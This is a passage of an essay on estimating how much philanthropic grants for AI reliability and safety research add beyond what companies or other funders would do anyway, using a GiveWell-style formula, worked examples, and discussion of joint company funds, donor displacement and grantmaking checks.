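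GiveWell expected a report by February 2025. In December 2025, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* mentioned the study but gave no findings from it. GiveWell rated its progress on understanding its effect on other funders at 5 out of 10, and said it had postponed most other work on this because of cuts in American aid. GiveWell made about $340 million in grants in 2024 and employs a large research staff, yet it still mostly guesses at these probabilities. A funder of AI research deals with more secretive companies, so it should expect its own numbers to be at least as rough.

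### A formula for reliability grants

The following illustrative formula, which is not GiveWell's own, adapts GiveWell's reasoning to research grants. Let *V* be the value of the funded project, in any unit that lets a funder compare proposals. Let *p* be the chance that someone else would have done the work without the grant, and *q* the share of *V* they would have delivered. Let *F* be the value of what they do with the money the grant frees.

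With the grant, the world gets *V*, plus *F* if someone else had been going to do the work. Without it, the world gets q·V with probability *p*. The difference is

net value = V(1 − p·q) + p·F

The malaria calculation is the case where the other funder would run the same programme equally well, so that q = 1.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and two proposals that each cost that much. Grant A would pay for a method of making chatbots' stated confidence more accurate on factual questions, a problem companies also work on. Grant B would pay for the study of confidence in summaries of hospital records. The funder thinks project A is more valuable but much more likely to happen without the grant. It sets q = 0.7 and F = 5 for both.

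| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project, *V* | 100 | 70 |
| Chance that someone else would do it, *p* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Value that would have come anyway, *V·p·q* | 42 | 4.9 |
| Value from freed money, *p·F* | 3 | 0.5 |
| Net value | 61 | 65.6 |

A is the better project, but B is the better grant.

Funders who fear that freed company money will speed up capability work would use a negative *F* for A. With *F* = −10, the net value of A falls to 52. A would become harmful overall only if *F* fell below about −97, which means that the freed money would have to do almost as much harm as the whole project does good. But *F* matters more as displacement becomes more complete. If a company was certain to do the same work equally well, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the net value is *F*, so a funder who thinks that freed company money does harm should expect the grant to do harm too.

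*F* can also be high, because a displaced funder may have similar aims. If another AI safety foundation would otherwise have paid for A, and its next project is worth 55 units, the net value of A is 58 + 0.6 × 55 = 91.

Splitting *p* by who would have done the work is therefore worthwhile. If there is a 40% chance that a company would have done A, with F = −10, and a 20% chance that another foundation would have paid for it, with F = 55, the freed money is worth −4 + 11 = 7 units on average. A's net value is then 65, almost the same as B's.

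*F* is also an average in another sense, because the grant often frees no money. A company may continue its own version of A because it never hears of the grant or doesn't trust outside work, or its next model may lose the fault as a by-product of other improvements. An *F* of 5 could mean that freed money would do 15 units of good but the company drops its project only a third of the time.

The formula leaves out crowding in, but a funder can add it the way GiveWell treats the magic pills. Suppose B's findings have a 25% chance of leading a company to pay for a fix worth 30 units, with money that would otherwise have done 10 units of good. That adds 0.25 × (30 − 10) = 5 units to B.

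The value a grant adds can depend as much on what the money would otherwise have funded as on what it funds now. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* compares two ways of influencing a donor. Moving $1 million from something worth 95 units per dollar to something worth 105 adds 10 million units, the same gain as moving it from something worthless to something worth 10 units per dollar. A grant that draws company money out of a project nobody needed may therefore do more good than one that draws money from a foundation that would have spent it well.

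### When a company would get there later

Without a grant, the most likely outcome is often that a company reaches the same result some months later. Suppose a result is worth 40 units a year for five years, or 200 units in all, and is then useless because AI models have changed so much. If a company would have reached it nine months later, the grant adds only nine months of use, worth 40 × 0.75 = 30 units. In the formula, *p* is 1, *q* is 170/200, or 0.85, and no money is freed.

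The grant's expected value is much higher if the company might never do the work. With a 60% chance that the company would do it nine months later and a 40% chance that nobody would, the grant adds an expected 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 200 = 98 units, 80 of which come from the second possibility. A funder in this position should spend more time estimating whether anyone else would do the work at all than whether they would take nine months or twelve.

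A grant for open research also adds more if the company would have kept its result secret. If secrecy had halved the benefit to the world, the company's version would have been worth 20 units a year for four and a quarter years, or 85 units. The grant then adds 115 units, even though the company was certain to do the research later.

These figures assume that the result is equally useful every year. If it is worth 80 units in the first year and 60, 40, 20 and 0 in the next four, the total is still 200, but a nine-month head start is worth 60. If the order is reversed, the head start is worth nothing, because the company catches up before the result becomes useful. Research on faults that will appear only in later models may follow this second pattern. A funder can justify such a grant by arguing that companies won't do the work, or won't do it well, but can hardly justify it by arguing that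 the grant will produce the result sooner.

The head start is measured from when people can use the result, rather than when a paper appears. If a company needs six months to adapt a university's method but could use its own method immediately, a nine-month lead in publication gives a head start of only three months, worth 10 units.

### Where the numbers come from

To guess *p* for the malaria programme, GiveWell starts at 25% in every location and then adjusts. For Togo it added 30 percentage points because international malaria funding there had grown, and 20 because other funders were already taking the charity's plans into account. It added another 20 for two smaller reasons and subtracted 30 in total, partly because it expected needs to rise. The result was 65%. Adding and subtracting points isn't proper probability theory, and the reasons may overlap. But a grantmaker who uses this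 method has to write the reasons down, so a colleague can dispute one without rejecting the whole estimate.

For a reliability grant, a funder can start with the base rate from studies of aid and subsidies, then adjust it by forecasting what companies will do. If the other party would have spent about as much as the grant, displacement of 20 cents per dollar corresponds to a *p* of about 20%, or more if some companies would carry on despite the grant. For the hospital study, the funder might add 15 points because a firm that sells records software is hiring people to test summaries, subtract 10 because staff at two AI companies know of no plans for similar work, and subtract 15 because the applicant has hospital data that few others could get. That gives the 10% used for Grant B.

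Funders can get a second opinion from outside forecasters. In 2025 GiveWell asked people to forecast cuts in American health aid, while its own estimate was a 50% cut (*Forecasting the Future of Global Health Funding*, 2025). A question about a reliability grant is harder to write. "Will companies work on calibration?" is too vague to score. "Will any company publish a test of its model's confidence on hospital summaries by the end of 2028, if this grant is not made?" is much better, but it can be scored only if the funder doesn't make the grant. Funders could therefore ask the same kind of question about proposals they reject to check their forecasters' accuracy.

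Company staff know more than forecasters but have reasons to give misleading answers. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) acknowledges that people who talk to a funder may exaggerate the chance that a programme will go unfunded without it. An engineer who wants a university to do useful work for free has the same incentive. Another might claim that the company is already handling the problem, because admitting otherwise looks bad. Questions about facts are safer than questions about intentions. A funder can ask whether anyone is working on the problem now, whether a team has ever proposed doing so, and what happened to the proposal.

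A company's stated reason for turning an idea down is especially useful. *The life (only) you can save* (Sandefur, 2024) lists possible reasons why governments and aid agencies pass over the programmes GiveWell funds, including doubts about the facts, different standards of evidence, bureaucracy, politics and a lack of capacity to run them. Each has a counterpart in a company. If managers rejected a calibration project because no product team wanted to own it, *p* is low and the project may be as good as it looks. If they rejected it because they had tried the method and it failed, *p* is also low, but *V* should fall too. Suppose the funder learns that Grant A was rejected for this second reason, and lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.1 and *V* from 100 to 40. The net value drops from 61 to 37.7, whereas adjusting only *p* would have raised it to 93.5.

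Applicants can say which other funders they have approached, how much they asked for and when they expect an answer. The grantmaker can then call those funders. It also helps to ask what the group would do with half the money or none. Some groups would continue more slowly with a student already on the payroll, in which case the applicant is the "someone else" in the definition of *p*. Joshi makes the related point that one deworming charity's ability to move its own money to other work depends heavily on how much of its income is unrestricted. A laboratory with a large unrestricted gift from a company can also move its own money to other work.

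A funder can also check what happened to proposals it almost funded. GiveWell plans to do this for programmes it nearly supported, looking at whether others paid for them and how long that took, but so far it has done so only in part. If 6 of a foundation's last 20 rejected reliability proposals went ahead anyway in much the same form, 30% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that the next proposal would go ahead without the foundation's grant. Rejected proposals are probably weaker than funded ones, so this guess may be too low for an outstanding applicant, who would find other money more easily.

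*q* is easier to estimate in parts. A company's version of Grant A might answer 90% of the question, and outsiders might get 80% of the benefit because the company would publish the method but not the code. Multiplying these gives about 0.7. Any delay reduces *q* further, as in the head-start example.

### Testing how much the guesses matter

Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes how staff often build several versions of a rough estimate, with optimistic and pessimistic inputs, to find out which inputs the result depends on. In rare cases they give each input a range of possible values and run a simulation. GiveWell does something similar for its malaria programme in Burkina Faso. Its best guess is that funging lowers the programme's cost-effectiveness by 43%, but it considers anything from 23% to 64% plausible. The overall estimate is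 18 times the value of cash, and varying funging alone across that range moves it to anywhere between 11 and 24 times.

For Grant A, changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Input | Range tried | Net value of A |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.3 to 0.8 | 80.5 to 48 |
| *q* | 0.4 to 0.9 | 79 to 49 |
| *F* | −10 to 20 | 52 to 70 |
| *V* | 50 to 200 | 32 to 119 |

B's net value was 65.6, so a change in any of the four inputs can change the ranking. A becomes the better grant if *p* is below about 0.53 rather than 0.6, and nobody can estimate a company's intentions that precisely.

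The results in this table depend most on the value of the project, and the range given for that value is reasonable. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reviews a grant to a charity that pays Nigerian parents to get their children vaccinated. GiveWell had predicted that the grant would prevent about 4,000 deaths and now thinks it prevented about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much as expected. If GiveWell can be wrong by a factor of two about vaccination, where it has trial evidence, an AI funder can easily be wrong by more about a research project, so a gap of 4.6 units between A and B is close to a tie.

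A funder can still improve the decision, because *p* is often easier to investigate than *V*. Nobody can know how valuable a method is until it has been developed, but a few calls may reveal whether a company already has a team. Suppose the funder thinks every value of *p* for A between 0.3 and 0.9 is equally likely, and keeps the other numbers fixed. B is then the better grant in about 62% of cases. If the funder could learn the true *p* before choosing, it would switch to A in the other 38%, and the expected value of its choice would rise from 65.6 to about 68.4. At the same value per dollar, the increase is worth roughly $26,000 on a $600,000 grant. Real enquiries never determine *p* exactly, but several days of a grantmaker's time cost far less than $26,000.

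Changing one input at a time can miss that *p* and *q* tend to rise together. A company that badly wants a result is more likely both to do the work and to do it well. Suppose A has two equally likely cases. In one, the company is keen, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.9. In the other, it is lukewarm, with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.7, but the average of *p*·*q* is 0.48, not 0.42, so A's net value is 55 instead of 61.

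### Common errors

Funders who share the cost of a project can easily count its value more than once. Suppose two foundations each have $300,000, and Grant A needs both contributions. Each foundation reasons that the project would fail without its money and credits itself with all 61 units, so together they claim 122 units from a grant that adds 61. This double counting can lead to bad decisions as well as inflated reports. If each could instead fund a separate smaller project worth 40 units on its own, both would still choose A because 61 is more than 40, and they would get 61 units in total instead of 80. They can avoid this by making the decision as if they were one funder with $600,000.

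A single funder can also penalise a proposal twice for displacement, by lowering *V* because "the area is crowded" and then applying *p*. *V* should be the value of the project assuming nobody else would ever do it.

Applicants' own estimates are a poor substitute for the funder's. After an open call for groups that encourage effective giving, Coefficient Giving reported that applicants used a wide range of methods to estimate their counterfactual impact, and it was considering a project to set clearer standards. Estimates made with different methods are not comparable, even if the applicants are honest. An AI researcher may also sincerely write that no company would do the work without knowing whether that is true. The funder should ask applicants for facts it can check and do the calculation itself, using the same method for every proposal.

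Secrecy makes *p* look lower than it is. A funder might start by thinking there is a 40% chance that somebody would do Grant B's research anyway, then cut its estimate to 10% after finding no papers or job advertisements. If such projects leave public signs only half the time, that cut is too large. The chance of a hidden project is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the chance of no project is 0.6, so *p* should fall only to 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. At 25%, B is worth 59 units, and A is the better grant again.

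Finally, *p* changes over time, and the grant can change it. If the chance that a company would do B's work is 10% in the first year, 40% in the second and 70% in the third, the average for a three-year grant that delivers equal value each year is 40%. The grant's net value is then 52.4, not the 65.6 a funder would get by using the first year's figure for all three years.

Other parties also learn what to expect from a funder. GiveWell suspects that some countries leave malaria programmes out of their budgets or their applications to other funders because they assume GiveWell will pay. When it filled gaps left by American aid cuts in April 2025, one reservation listed in its *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* (2025) was that this might signal that philanthropy would fill larger gaps, and so weaken the incentive to restore government funding. In AI, a company might never start a calibration team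 because it expects a well-funded university group to keep publishing. When the grant comes up for renewal, the funder will see no company work and conclude that *p* is low, although its own earlier grants are the reason. The funder should instead ask what the company would do if it knew a year ahead that the money would stop.

A grant can also attract money from other funders. Uganda had never run malaria medicine campaigns of this kind before GiveWell paid for some there. The government later expanded them across a whole region and asked the Global Fund, an international health funder, to pay for them in four of the region's nine districts. GiveWell's 2018 method covered only short-term effects, so staff considered such possibilities separately, without quantifying them. A funder of a new kind of reliability test might do the same if it can name the company likely to take over the test.

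A grant diverts researchers' time as well as money. The researchers who carry out Grant A would otherwise have done something else, which may also have been valuable if they are among the few people who can do good reliability research. *V* should therefore be the project's value minus the value of what its researchers would otherwise have done. If they would have produced 30 units of other reliability research, *V* for Grant A is 70 instead of 100, before accounting for any company's plans.

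## Choosing, designing and checking grants

A funder can raise the additionality of its grants by choosing work that companies have little reason to do and by setting terms that make displacement less likely. It can also collect evidence that improves its next estimate of additionality.

### Four kinds of grant

Work with little commercial use is the most obvious choice for a grant, because a company that spends nothing on a question has no spending to cut in response. The nonprofit Redwood Research did early research on AI control, an area with no company papers in the 2024 count, so a company was probably not about to publish the same thing. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists Redwood among its successes and reports that institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute now do similar research. However, this is a funder's account of its own grant,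 and the 2024 forecast was that companies would do more work on control anyway. Companies also often won't use work they wouldn't pay for, so a low *p* (the chance that someone else would do the project) can come with a low *V* (its value).

Independent evaluation can be worth funding even when a company could test its own model's calibration, because customers and regulators have reason to trust an outsider's test more, and one test applied to several companies' models allows comparisons. Coefficient Giving supported two such tests, Cybench for cyberattack skills and LAB-Bench for biological risks, and evaluators now use both on leading models before release. Without Cybench, they would have used some other test, so the grant added only Cybench's advantage over that test. Replication may be more neglected. A small group could cheaply rerun a company's published calibration results on a released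 model, but few companies will pay for a check that might embarrass them. Before paying a grantee that needs access to an unreleased model, the funder should see a written agreement covering access and the right to publish bad results.

A grant can also pay for work that companies keep private to be done openly, by requiring the grantee to release its code, data and failed attempts by a fixed date. Suppose a company already has a method but outsiders get only 20% of the benefit. Then *p* is 1, the share delivered anyway (*q*) is 0.2, and an open version adds 80% of the method's value even though it duplicates the company's work. But other AI companies can use an open method at once, so these grants may displace a lot of those companies' spending. Openness can also do harm if the work shows how to defeat a chatbot's defences. Paying the company to publish its method is unlikely to help, because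 lack of money isn't what stops it.

Arora and colleagues found that university-trained people helped companies innovate, which suggests that training new researchers is worth funding, but the effect of a training programme is hard to measure. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. This figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the programme. If a programme trains 100 people at $50,000 each, and 80 enter the field but 60 would have entered it anyway, it adds 20 researchers at $250,000 each, not 80 at $62,500. Even 20 may be too high, since a graduate who joins an AI company may take a job that somebody equally good would have filled.

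### The case for independent funding

*The case for independent AI safety funding* comes from people connected to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants for work on long-term risks. It appeared soon after leading AI companies announced a joint safety fund in late 2023, and argues that research at nonprofits and universities needs independent money for four reasons: companies' incentives, diversity of viewpoints, diversity of methods, and the training of newcomers.

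The incentives argument for grants is that companies prefer solutions that improve their finances and may play down serious risks. This is plausible, but it is weakest for reliability, where a company's interests and the public's overlap most. It supports a grant to study a fault that customers don't notice, but not reliability grants in general.

One reason to fund outside researchers is that they can criticise a company more freely than its staff can. Additionality should be high for this work, because a company can hardly supply its own independent critic. This reason applies to evaluation and public analysis, but not to work such as a new training method for calibration, which is equally useful whoever invents it. Grantees who depend on a company's computing, or hope for a job there, may not be very free to criticise it either.

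The claim about methods is that companies largely neglect adversarial robustness, alignment theory and interpretability research on small models. The part about robustness was doubtful even then. Delaney and colleagues found ten company papers on robustness up to July 2024, and Meta released its filter Llama Guard in December 2023. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* supports the broader claim that small groups are better at exploring new methods. It concedes that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and encourages outsiders to pursue conceptual, theoretical and speculative ideas. OpenAI was announcing a gift to outside researchers, so it had some reason to stress their importance. Still, the concession suggests that a theoretical proposal is less likely to duplicate OpenAI's work than one that needs a leading model and a lot of computing.

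The claim that companies fund established researchers and don't focus on training newcomers may still be right. But a new donor to MATS or BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, would now have to worry mainly about displacing Coefficient Giving rather than companies. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS and about $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact.

### Funds that companies help to pay for

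The largest joint fund of this kind is the Alignment Project, which supports outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services provided computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. More backers brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

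OpenAI explicitly claims that its £5.6 million share was additional. It says the money created no new programme and did not influence selection, but let the fund support more projects that experts had already vetted. This is a believable account of what happened inside the fund. At an average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's share pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. The number of additional projects would be lower if another backer would have provided part of that money, and the fund did raise about £6.4 million from others in the same period.

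The claim leaves out OpenAI's own budget. The $7.5 million may be new money for safety research, or it may be existing money that OpenAI moved from other university grants or an internal team. The sum is about 0.04% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, too little for the company's accounts to show which. An OpenAI vice-president told Computer Weekly (*UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*) that the gift "complements our internal alignment work", which could be true in either case.

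The best evidence would be the company's total spending on outside safety research, defined the same way each year, for the year before the gift and the two years after it. If the total rises by roughly the size of the gift, the money is probably new, though the company might have increased its giving anyway. If the total stays flat because other grants have stopped, the company has relabelled existing funding. Without these figures, a funder can ask which budget paid for the gift, whether any university lost a direct grant from the company that year, and whether the company had already planned to support any of the funded projects itself. It is best to ask while the fund is looking for partners.

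Gifts in kind are even harder to judge. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. If a grantee given $50,000 in credits would have spent $20,000 of its own money on the service, the credits free that $20,000 for other uses and pay for $30,000 of extra experiments that the grantee did not think were worth the full price. The credits may also steer the research towards what the service can do.

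*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK government is putting £100 million into a biosecurity laboratory, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to models. If the £200 million is at list price and both companies earn almost $7 per dollar of serving costs, as Anthropic did in early 2026, supplying it all would cost them about £30 million, plus any sales they lose because computing capacity is short. Access to an unreleased model could still be worth more to researchers than the price assigned to it, since they can't buy it anywhere. A funder comparing contributions should therefore record cash and credits separately.

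The AI Safety Fund is smaller and older. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with over $10 million from themselves and philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Its second round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Most of the projects test for dangerous abilities or build tools to detect misuse, but two study systems of several interacting AI agents, an area that Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect. Companies may therefore be willing to pay for outside work on questions they won't study themselves.

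The Forum does not say how much each backer gave, which is the important number for a philanthropist. Suppose the partners had agreed on a target of $10 million and the companies had promised to cover the rest. A foundation that gave $1 million would then have saved the companies $1 million and added nothing to the fund. If the companies had instead promised to match each philanthropic dollar, the same gift would have brought in another $1 million. All four companies could easily have paid for the whole fund, so a foundation should join a similar fund only if it has a written matching commitment or a clear idea of what the companies would do if it refused.

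A fund's independence can also change after donors have given their money. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, first ran the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian closed in 2025 and the Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, took over. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund will spend only its remaining money, on narrow projects. The Alignment Project has become less certain too. The UK AI Security Institute first announced a second round for summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The Alignment Project also examined 41 shortlisted proposals that it did not support. A philanthropist could ask those applicants whether they still need money, and would start with much better information than an open call provides, though the project has already funded the best proposals.

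### When philanthropists displace each other

Funders with similar aims can each hold back in the hope that another will pay. Suppose two foundations both value a robustness project at 60 units, and each has a next-best project worth 40. Each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will fund the robustness project. If each counts only the 30% chance that the other won't, funding the project is worth 60 × 0.3 = 18 units to it, which is less than 40. Both then fund their next-best projects, and neither funds the robustness project, even though both value it more.

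A grant's value also includes what the other funder does with the money it frees. If one foundation funds a project that the other would have funded, the other can spend its money on something worth 40 units. The grant is then worth 18 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 units, more than the alternative. When funders have the same aims and equally good alternatives, the better project is always the better grant, and they should agree on who pays. Waiting makes sense when the other party would use the freed money badly, as some funders fear AI companies would.

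Some donors try to avoid displacement by acting as a donor of last resort, funding only what everyone else has refused. One such donor can be useful, but two will wait for each other, and a project can lose staff during the delay. Other funders may also have refused for good reasons, so a string of refusals should lower *V* as well as *p*. A conditional offer is usually better. The foundation promises the money now and reduces its grant if the applicant finds support elsewhere by a set date. The reduction should be smaller than the amount the applicant raises. If a group with a $600,000 offer wins $200,000 from a government agency and loses $200,000 from the foundation, it gains nothing by applying to the agency. If the foundation instead reduces its grant by $100,000, it and the group are each $100,000 better off.

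Donors can also displace one another even when none of them waits for others to give. When one donor funds the best opportunities in a field, the next dollar from anyone else does less good. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that, after this gift, Coefficient Giving expected marginal donations through GiveWell to become less cost-effective and thought it partly reasonable for other donors to give elsewhere. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing fast enough that the same could happen there.

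Coefficient Giving argues the opposite for new donors to AI safety, estimating that they can typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures, its main partner, does at the margin. It gives no calculation for this estimate, but it offers four reasons. Good Ventures turns down some good opportunities, such as funding certain conservative policy groups. Many grantees, especially in policy, need a mix of funders to be credible. Other donors can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots. The field as a whole has too little money.

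Part of the second reason is that some grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. This helps less than it seems to. Let the grantee's work be worth *v* per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grant be worth 1. The new donor's dollar and the unlocked dollar together do 2*v* of good, but the unlocked dollar would have done 1 elsewhere, so the gain is

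2v − 1

If *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. To reach Coefficient Giving's range of two to five this way, *v* must be between 1.5 and 3, so the grantee must already be much better than Good Ventures' marginal grants.

A separate rough estimate, also from someone who encourages new donors, is that groups that couldn't get Good Ventures money had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That agrees with the lower part of Coefficient Giving's range. Both estimates depend on opportunities that Good Ventures won't fund, and most of the examples are in policy. Good Ventures funds a lot of university research, so the multiple for an ordinary robustness grant is probably much closer to one. The blind-spot argument is stronger for technical work. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand technical safety grants and is glad that a smaller fund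 was already making them. Calibration is not on its list of 21 research areas. This might be another blind spot, or Coefficient Giving may have left calibration out because it expects companies to do that work.

### Research or political advocacy

Some people argue that additional donations should no longer go to research. In the 2026 version of this argument, the evidence is that large technology companies spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety advocacy body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spent $310,000. The reasoning is that research protects people only if companies use it, and competition discourages them from using anything costly, whereas a law can oblige all of them to do so. Research groups can already get tens of millions of dollars from institutional funders. Most private foundations avoid lobbying groups for legal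 reasons, and other large funders avoid them for fear of damaging their reputations, which leaves a gap for individual donors.

American tax law makes this advice more expensive to follow. Gifts to ordinary charities, which may do only limited lobbying, are deductible, but gifts to groups that may lobby freely are not. For a donor with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift to a research charity costs $658,750 after federal tax. The donor can therefore give $1 million to research or $658,750 to lobbying at the same cost, so a dollar of lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to be the better choice. The figures are different for donors who give shares.

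Readers who replied agreed with much of this but disputed some details. One pointed out that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than legal status, because several ordinary charities do advocacy and are also short of money. The same reader was unsure whether lobbying was better than other advocacy, and noted that outsiders struggle to tell which lobbyists are good. Another corrected the evidence on Coefficient Giving by naming five policy grants of over $1 million each, in addition to the three originally found in its 2025 list. A third, with five or six years of experience in lobbying and advocacy, had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous 6 to 12 months. That fits a shortage of money rather than people, but it is one person's search in one country.

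The headline comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Technology companies lobby on taxes, competition and many other issues besides AI, and the $310,000 is only one safety group's spending on lobbying. Anthropic alone gave $20 million to an advocacy group that favours safeguards. A ratio of spending also doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve, in advocacy or in reliability research. Advocacy grants can also be offset if the industry responds by spending more.

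For someone interested in reliability, the best argument for advocacy is that regulation is one of the reasons companies do this research. A rule requiring developers to report calibration for medical uses could draw in far more company money than any grant. But the rule would need a test that regulators trust, which somebody has to develop. The case against funding research is therefore stronger for a tenth calibration method than for the first good test in an important setting. A foundation that can't legally or practically pay for lobbying can still favour research that a regulator could use.

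### Checking what a grant added

The most useful check is for the funder to write down, before deciding on a grant, the research question, the chance that a company or another funder would answer it without the grant, and by what date. The funder can score its forecasts for rejected projects by contacting the applicants two years later and searching for company work on the same questions. Rejected applicants have little reason to reply, so the funder might pay them a small fee.

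A lottery among near-equal proposals avoids the bias from comparing funded projects with weaker rejected ones. Suppose reviewers cannot rank 40 proposals against each other and the funder has money for 20. It funds 20 at random and tracks all 40. If 6 of the 20 unfunded projects go ahead anyway, the best estimate of *p* for proposals like these is 30%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If five funders did the same and 30 of their 100 unfunded projects went ahead, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%.

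Even one small lottery can show that a funder's forecasts were poor. Suppose the funder had given each of the 20 losing projects a 10% chance of going ahead without the grant. It would then have expected two to do so. If the forecasts were right and the cases independent, six or more would go ahead only about 1% of the time. The lottery sacrifices little, because by assumption the reviewers could not tell which of the 40 projects were better.

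A lottery among proposals reveals much less about how companies respond to grants. If a funder supports one calibration project and rejects a similar one, an AI company can respond to the published result by dropping its own work on both, and comparing the two projects would not show this effect. To measure it, the funder would have to randomly choose which of several separate research questions to fund, then compare what companies later produce on the funded and unfunded questions. Few funders have enough questions to do this, and the comparison would miss any work that companies keep secret.

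Of the checks on a grant, funders most like to report adoption. Adoption is easy to trace for a benchmark, whose name appears in companies' documents, but hard for a training method, which can't be seen in a finished model. A funder that rewards traceable results will therefore tend to fund more benchmarks. Adoption alone also doesn't show additionality, so the grantee should name a likely user of the result at the start. After about 18 months, the funder can ask that person what their team used before, what it would have used without the result, and how much later it would have started using that alternative.

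AI safety funders are known to do parts of this:

| Funder | Known practice |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Scores applications from −5 to +5 and funds those whose average passes a threshold |
| Longview Philanthropy | Gives donors numerical predictions of the outcomes of grants it recommends |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Passes its advisers' anonymous comments to applicants and allows a round of questions |
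| Coefficient Giving | Publishes criteria for AI governance grants; reports who uses some grantees' work |
| Alignment Project | Uses stated criteria, expert reviewers and a moderation board |

Longview's predictions are the closest to the forecasts described here, but they concern the grants' outcomes, not what companies would have done. No AI safety funder appears to have published a follow-up of its rejected applicants, the results of a lottery, or a scored forecast of company research, though some may do these things privately.

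### Criticism of grantmaking procedure

The harshest critic of these funders used to run a small advocacy group that closed after they turned it down. Before that, he ran grant rounds for homelessness services, for which federal law required a written scoring guide, independent judges and published scores. He found nothing comparable at five large AI safety funders. He also found almost nobody on their staff with grantmaking experience outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with the money available. The rejection letters he received contained no scores. Coefficient Giving wrote that his group's "counterfactual impact" did not clear an especially high bar, but did not explain how it had estimated that impact or where it had set the bar.

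Grantmakers gave the critic several answers. One had once favoured scoring projects by how much they reduced the chance of catastrophe, but now thought such estimates so difficult that qualitative judgement was the best available option. Another said his fund deliberately employed people with different principles and so had no common criteria. A third worried that applicants would try to raise their scores by, for example, holding hundreds of pointless meetings. The critic replied that a funder can add a measure of quality, and can overrule the scores if it records its reasons.

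His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. A short rejection letter doesn't show that the funder had no detailed analysis, and Coefficient Giving has said that most outside guesses about why it refused a grant are wrong. He also had a personal stake, and he was writing about policy work. Counting beds in a shelter is much easier than counting useful ideas, and a scoring guide for reliability research that rewarded papers per dollar would favour the sort of project that agents can now do cheaply.

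*My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects* says the field long ignored cost-effectiveness because money was plentiful, but it contains no calculations itself. *GiveWell for AI safety* estimates the value of marginal gifts to AI safety nonprofits based on about 20 hours of work, and its author expected that 100 hours would have led to quite different conclusions. Even GiveWell guesses how much its grants displace other funding, so a precise scoring system for AI research would mostly hide the guesses behind its scores.

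A formal selection process doesn't guarantee that anyone asks about additionality. The UK AI Security Institute assessed Alignment Project applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria covers whether the work would have happened anyway, so a process like this can choose excellent projects that a company or another funder was about to pay for.

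The critic's case for written reasons is stronger. A funder that refuses a grant for low counterfactual impact must have some view of who else would do the work, and a colleague can't test that view unless somebody records it. He estimated that about half a percent of a $100 million programme, or roughly $600,000 a year, would pay for designing and explaining proper criteria. A funder making a few reliability grants a year would need far less. It could write one page per decision, giving *V*, *p*, *q* and the likely use of any freed money, the reason for each number, and a date for reviewing them. This would take a few hours and give the next grantmaker recorded estimates to correct.
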